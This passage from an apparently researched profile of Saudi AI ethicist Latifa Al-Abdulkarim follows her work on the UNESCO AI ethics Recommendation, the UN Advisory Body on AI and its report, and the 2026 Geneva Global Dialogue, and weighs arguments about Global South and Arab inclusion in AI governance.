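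She was more definite about Saudi Arabia. After SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, had listed the agency's guidelines and frameworks, she called them a clear example of how to balance innovation and regulation. She pointed to the frameworks themselves and to the number of AI offices in government bodies. These show activity, but not whether anyone has built a system differently or withdrawn one as a result. She also said that the country needs to monitor its progress and revise its guidelines.

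Drawing on her profession, she told legislators in Kyoto to use AI themselves to summarise and compare laws when time is short. In Riyadh she asked Fuad Siddiqui, of the consultancy EY, to work with parliaments on tools that summarise legislation and find gaps in it. He described a "future technology observatory" that EY was helping one government set up to assess new kinds of AI before they arrive. The observatory resembles her policy labs. Her standard for explanations ought to apply to these legislative tools too, because a summary that omits an exception could mislead a committee.

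She had also told the Kyoto meeting that overseeing the responsible public bodies is one of a parliament's two main jobs. A Pakistani participant then asked what could be done when a state shuts down the internet for political gain. Shrestha and Benifei said members of parliament should make the government show that the measure was necessary and proportionate. Al-Abdulkarim said her country did not have the problem and referred the question to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, but added that the aim should be "not to control the accessibility of the Internet no matter what".

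### The UNESCO Recommendation

Her views on international standards come partly from her work in the expert group that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, set up to draft a global text on AI ethics. She joined the group in 2020. Governments negotiated over its draft, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation, which is not binding, sets out four values (broad ends, such as human dignity), ten principles (standards of conduct, such as human oversight) and eleven areas for policy action.

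She told the Kyoto audience that the group had around 24 members from different regions and backgrounds, and that they clashed over which values and principles to choose and how to tell the two apart. She did not describe her own position in those arguments, and her profile on the Internet Governance Forum's website mentions only that she joined to contribute. Parts of the Recommendation resemble her later arguments. For instance, it makes the proper level of explainability depend on the context and includes public literacy among its principles. But the group and then the member states worked on the text, so the resemblance doesn't show that she wrote any of it.

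She concluded from the experience that global agreement is possible and that each country should then adapt the result. She said governments should consider their own values and cultural norms and "select from those global principles what is exactly important to you". She gave the example of Saudi Arabia, which had chosen its principles, put a body in charge of them and offered government bodies incentives to comply. She also cited the planned Riyadh centre for AI research and ethics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports that the Saudi cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026.

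Letting governments adapt the principles to national law makes agreement easier to reach, and a text that ignored those laws would probably go unused. It is riskier to let governments pick the principles they find important, because they can skip the ones that would restrain them, such as the Recommendation's opposition to using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. She did not say whether any of the principles should be compulsory.

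She held other advisory posts in the same period. Saudipedia records that she joined the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AI for Humanity in 2020, as well as a Forum project on AI tools for executives. The council worked on technical remedies for unfairness in AI. She had belonged since 2018 to an initiative by the engineers' association IEEE on the ethics of autonomous systems. Saudipedia does not describe her contributions to any of them.

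### Training and the place of women in AI

At the first Riyadh session, Li said that training should go beyond technical skills to include ethics and regulation. Al-Abdulkarim agreed, saying that training had to cross disciplines and that the IGF was for everyone who should help shape the digital future. Later in the session, she said that the world most lacked experts who could find technical solutions for transparency and explainability.

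The two demands are compatible because they concern different people. A judge or civil servant needs to know enough to question a system's output, while someone else has to build a system whose output can be explained. At the second session, a Romanian senator with a doctorate in mathematics described the first need, saying that most of the know-how lies outside parliament. Bartoletti replied that companies could supply technical knowledge, but that it is a legislator's job to decide what kind of society people want in twenty years.

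On the second need, training specialists may be easier than keeping them. El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke of a worldwide war for talent, and Shrestha had said in Kyoto that so many educated people leave Nepal that nobody is left to carry out good policies. A country can pay to train experts in responsible AI and then lose them to a foreign company. Al-Abdulkarim did not discuss how to keep them.

Her public work for women in AI is easier to document than her arguments about it. On 8 March 2021 she was a panellist at "Girl Trouble", an online discussion that UNESCO and the World Economic Forum held for International Women's Day. According to the announcement, reprinted as BigDATAwire's *UNESCO and World Economic Forum Hosting ‘Breaking Through Bias in AI’* (2021), women made up only 22% of AI professionals, and companies hiring for AI and data science estimated that women sent in fewer than 1%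 of the applications. The announcement also described bias in AI products, including voice assistants that present women as submissive.

The two may be connected, since a team without women is less likely to notice such a fault. But hiring more women would not by itself correct a model that had learned from biased data. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for the women's organisation Soroptimist International, Gries lists remedies from the discussion that go beyond hiring. These are mentoring for girls, more women at every level of technology, transparent code, and more accountability for companies and governments. Gries doesn't attribute any of them to a particular speaker, so we can't assume Al-Abdulkarim proposed them, though the emphasis on transparency is consistent with what she said in Riyadh.

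Profiles of her from that period praise her but include few of her arguments. TryEngineering's 2020 profile, *These Engineers are Leading the Way in Artificial Intelligence Research*, credits her with teaching the next generation of AI experts and advising the Saudi government, but does not quote her.

In the same year, she was named one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" and appeared in a Forbes article on women defining the AI movement. The World Economic Forum's *Latifa AlAbdulkarim* lists these honours separately, but UNESCO's announcement wrongly credited Forbes with both. Her research had earlier won an award at the doctoral consortium of JURIX 2013, a conference on legal information systems.

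## What did she do at the UN, and what is her case for Arab and Global South inclusion?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020. That October, Saudi Arabia hosted an early consultation on it at SDAIA's first Global AI Summit in Riyadh. According to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia host a meeting to discuss a Proposed UN Advisory Body*, a UN official opened the discussion, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ethiopia contributed. Ajel News also reported that such bodies usually consist of member states, UN institutions, companies, universities and civil society groups.

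Guterres instead appointed 39 individuals from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. He convened them for 12 months from 26 October 2023, according to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* web page. They wrote an interim report in under two months, consulted more than 2,000 people over five months, and produced the final report in under three months.

The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists a mixed group. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, co-chaired the body. The members included professors from China, Russia and South Africa, a Franciscan friar, and Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Pakistan. Members from Arab countries included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, and Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian digital rights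 lawyer. Executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony were also members, so they helped write advice on governing their own industry.

### Whom did she represent?

The UN says members served "in their personal capacity", but Saudi sources, including Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Selected as Member of UN AI Advisory Body* and Saudipedia, describe Al-Abdulkarim as representing the Kingdom. SDAIA sent a delegation with her to the members' first in-person meeting, in New York, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting*.

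The UN describes her position as formally a personal appointment by Guterres, so her agreement to the final report did not commit her government to anything in it. In practice, the separation between members and their governments was less clear. A serving minister such as Al Olama could hardly set aside his government's views, and Al-Abdulkarim had Saudi officials beside her at two meetings, though there is no evidence that they told her what to say. Most likely, the Saudi government treated her personal appointment as a national one, which fits what Ajel had led its readers to expect in 2020.

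Only one statement she made at the Advisory Body can be traced, from a meeting during the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, where members discussed how to build countries' capacity in AI. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Discusses AI Capacity Building at UN Advisory Board Meeting* reports that she highlighted the Kingdom's efforts to create an integrated system for cooperation and innovation in data and AI. This describes Saudi policy and doesn't indicate which recommendations she wanted. The same article says that representatives of 38 countries attended, apparently a mistaken reference to her 38 fellow members.

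SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, called her "a very active member" when they shared a stage in Riyadh in December 2024, but he gave no example. At the same session, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the International Telecommunication Union recalled that the Advisory Body's discussions had shown that many terms, including fairness, safety and transparency, lacked internationally agreed definitions (Digital Watch has the transcript). Al-Abdulkarim's call that day for scientific consensus on definitions may have come from those discussions. The report does not credit passages to individual members, so her contribution to it is unknown.

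### What the final report found and proposed

The members published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. Their main evidence on representation is a count of each country's memberships in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belong to all of them and 118 to none. A draft slide presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the full distribution.

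| Initiatives joined, out of seven | Countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). This is partly due to the choice of initiatives. One of the seven initiatives is the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, so no other country could get a full score. The others are the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The count also ignores countries that took part only through the European Union or the African Union.

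The sample deliberately excludes UN texts, including the UNESCO Recommendation that Al-Abdulkarim helped to draft. News reports sometimes omitted this qualification. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*, for instance, described the 118 countries as missing from "any conversation". They had taken part in conversations at the UN but lacked a place in the smaller groups where the countries with the largest AI companies meet.

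Saudi Arabia is not one of the 118 countries. It belongs to the G20, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and has far more money for data centres than most of the 118. An argument for including the Global South therefore applies less well to Saudi Arabia than to, say, Yemen or Mauritania.

The report makes seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel that regularly assesses what AI can do, its risks and where knowledge is lacking.
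2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings.
3. A standards exchange, where standards bodies, companies and others keep track of definitions and technical standards and identify gaps.
4. A capacity development network linking centres that offer training, computing power and data to researchers and public officials.
5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data and models.
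6. A global framework for AI data, with common principles on where training data comes from and how people may use it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support and coordinate the rest.

The members decided not to recommend a full international agency yet. They wrote that if the risks become more serious and more concentrated, states may need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

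A serious criticism of that caution is that nothing on the list could stop a company from releasing a harmful system or make it repair one. The panel can publish findings for discussion at the dialogue, but a country that takes part gets no new power over the foreign companies that sell it AI, and may still have to accept their products unchanged.

The reply is that an agency with real powers would need a treaty, and the states that host the leading companies would have to let it inspect them, which they had shown little sign of accepting in 2024. The General Assembly could create a panel and a dialogue much sooner, by a vote. States that disagree about the dangers will also not agree on what an inspector should look for. This is a good argument for starting with a panel and a dialogue, as the members proposed, but a weaker one for stopping there, and the report leaves open the possibility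 of an agency.

### Language, culture and imported risk

Al-Abdulkarim made her own case for inclusion in a few remarks at the two sessions she moderated in Riyadh. At the first, she praised Saudi Arabia for considering culture and building systems that suit their context. She later said it was crucial to include "all the data sets in all the languages", partly restating what Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the Moroccan minister, had just said about language.

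Al-Abdulkarim made her most distinctive point at the second session, with members of parliament. After Ivana Bartoletti of Wipro told them to start from the risks they wanted to prevent, Al-Abdulkarim replied that countries import much of their technology. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, she said a legislator can consider national risks but must also think about "the risks that I didn't choose", which are present anyway.

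The remark points to a gap in risk-based regulation. The EU can write a list of risks and expect large companies to adapt, because they want to sell to its some 450 million people. If a small country does the same, companies may ignore its list or stop selling there. By the time its parliament debates a system, someone abroad has already chosen the training data, decided which languages to test and set limits on what the system will say. The country's legislators had no part in these choices, only some of which will suit the country.

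She did not say what an importing country should do about it. The country could build its own models, which is expensive. It could require foreign companies to test their systems in local languages before selling them to public bodies, which is cheaper but requires people who can judge the tests. Or it could set common conditions with other countries, which would make the UN's work directly useful to it. Her advice in Kyoto, that parliaments should share policies and standards through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, is closest to this last option.

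The Advisory Body made a similar argument. In a press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, it warned that a few companies in a few countries could impose the effects of AI on most people "without their having any say". Artigas went further, telling Essaid (2024) in an interview for *How AI bias is impacting the Global South* that companies make today's technology in the interest of the Global North. But the Advisory Body's report is mainly about who takes part in making the rules, while Al-Abdulkarim's remarks are mainly about whether the product works for the people who receive it. A country might win a seat at every meeting and still have only poor models in its own language, or get excellent models from a foreign company and have no say over them.

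El Fallah Seghrouchni developed the language argument in more detail. Africa has around 800 dialects, she said, and nobody can ask all their speakers to use English. Morocco alone has three regional languages, which differ considerably even though their speakers understand one another. Some of these languages lack the basic resources that programmers need to build a model. She also warned that a system that works in Arabic may fail in another dialect. Even a very good model of standard Arabic could therefore serve many Moroccans badly, which makes it hard to treat "Arab inclusion" as one thing.

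Her remedy was to "do more with less" by using smaller models and choosing data carefully for each purpose. She said a system for courts doesn't need data about health. Al-Abdulkarim agreed and added that "we are calling for low compute model for saving energy". This idea is attractive for a country with few data centres, but small models are generally less capable, and a government that relied on them might fall further behind in work that needs the best models.

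Basma Ammari of Meta, speaking "as an Arab", said that if all the data came from the Global North, AI would not reflect her culture and history. She suggested that governments digitise their national archives, remove private information and make the rest available for training. This would probably improve the models, but it would also give Meta and its competitors valuable material for free unless governments asked for something in return. A Cuban delegate at the same session said her country had already collected and organised its national data but lacked the computing power to use it. If Cuba opened its archives, foreigners would train the models.

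Bogdan-Martin mentioned an even more basic obstacle, that a third of humanity is not yet online. Language data can do little for those people until they are connected.

### Do seats for states bring in their people?

Guterres said that the UN's new dialogue on AI "gives every country a seat at the table" (IT-Online). Each country's seat is filled by its government. In a statement at the UN, the Saudi ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, welcomed the new scientific panel and called for dialogue with companies, academics and civil society. But he insisted that any arrangements for governing AI give member states a central role and respect each country's sovereignty (Riyadh Daily).

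A good argument for starting with states is that only a government can pass a law, negotiate with a large company on behalf of a whole market, or pay for a public data set in a language that few customers speak. If Morocco is absent, nobody else at the meeting is likely to raise the problems of its regional languages.

But a government may not want to raise them, and some of the people affected may have complaints about the government itself. A seat held by officials does little for someone who fears that those officials will use AI to monitor what he writes online. This is a practical concern in Saudi Arabia, where courts have imprisoned people for their posts. Al-Abdulkarim's phrase "the risks that I didn't choose" also applies to citizens whose own state picks the system, but she did not extend it to them.

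Appointing people in a personal capacity is one way to reduce the problem. It allowed Guterres to put Dad and Farahat, who work on digital rights, on the same body as a minister. How well this works depends on who chooses the members. And when national media call a member the country's representative, the public may not learn that she was free to disagree with her government.

Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general, focused more closely on the people affected when he asked in Riyadh for more capacity building in the Global South "at the local community levels". His request suggests a test of inclusion that could be more useful than counting delegations, which is whether a speaker of a minority language can report that a public system misinterprets her words, and whether anyone then has to fix it.

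### From the report to Geneva

World leaders took up the first two recommendations almost at once, adopting the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Compact committed them to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In Riyadh three months later, Al-Abdulkarim linked the Compact to the need for consensus, policy dialogue and interoperability, meaning rules that work together across borders. The General Assembly set up the panel and the global dialogue in a resolution of 26 August 2025. It made the dialogue yearly, although the Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year.

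In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the positions, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, chair the panel.

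Al-Abdulkarim is not on the Panel, and neither is any other Saudi. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people, two of them from Arab countries. Tuka Alhanai, of the UAE, leads research at New York University Abu Dhabi on machine learning that supports sensitive human decisions. Mennatallah El-Assady, of Egypt, works at ETH Zürich on visual tools that help people work with AI. They make up 5% of the Panel, while Arab states make up about 11% of the UN's membership and around 6% of the world's population. The Arab world therefore looks under-represented by number of states but about fairly represented by population.

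The confusion over personal capacity has also continued. Al Jundi's *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr Tuqa Al Hanai*, a report from the UAE, calls Alhanai one of the representatives of the Arab region. But governments officially represent the region in these proceedings. When diplomats discussed the Panel's work in June 2026, Saudi Arabia spoke for the League of Arab States, and the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) endorsed its statement.

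The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), an announcement from the Saudi communications ministry, listed Al-Abdulkarim in a delegation led by the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. The ministry still described her as a member of the Advisory Body, whose 12-month term had ended in October 2024. The delegation also included the state's Human Rights Commission and a centre for cultural communication, but the ministry named no independent civil society group. Under the rules in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity, so if Al-Abdulkarim attended, this time she represented an institution.

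There is no record of her speaking there, but Alswaha did. He warned that a handful of countries hold the most advanced models and data centres, and said this creates a shared duty to include the rest of the world. He promised that the Kingdom, as the centre of the Arab and Islamic world, would develop language models for a large part of humanity, and he called for access to AI to become a human right (Okaz). He shares her concern for language. However, a right of access would entitle people to use AI without giving them any influence over how it works, and it doesn't address the risks of an imported system.

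Al-Ghamdi met the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice president and Germany's digital minister alongside the Dialogue. He promoted Saudi governance frameworks and the Riyadh centre for AI research and ethics, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*.

The recommendation worked in the narrow sense of getting more countries to attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. If all the delegations were from UN member states, at least 88 of those countries were outside the 75 that had joined any of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample.

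The Dialogue produced no binding commitments. Its main output is a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI's promise depends on weighing its risks and on building capacity as well as access, which goes beyond Alswaha's call for access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The Cuban delegate had made a similar point in Riyadh. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

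None of the four specifies who will pay. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, had asked the Dialogue for financing and measurable progress. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session straight after the meeting where civil society groups pressed a different point. The moderator argued for wider participation and for rules that start from how people live (Global Network Initiative).

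The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Smaller groups have continued to make policy. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, brought Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil into its discussions (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In December Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an urgent international agreement on AI, with independent experts monitoring developers. He plans to seek it through the G20 when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 (Asharq Al-Awsat). Saudi Arabia is a G20 member. None of the 118 countries has its own G20 seat, although the African ones are represented collectively through the African Union.
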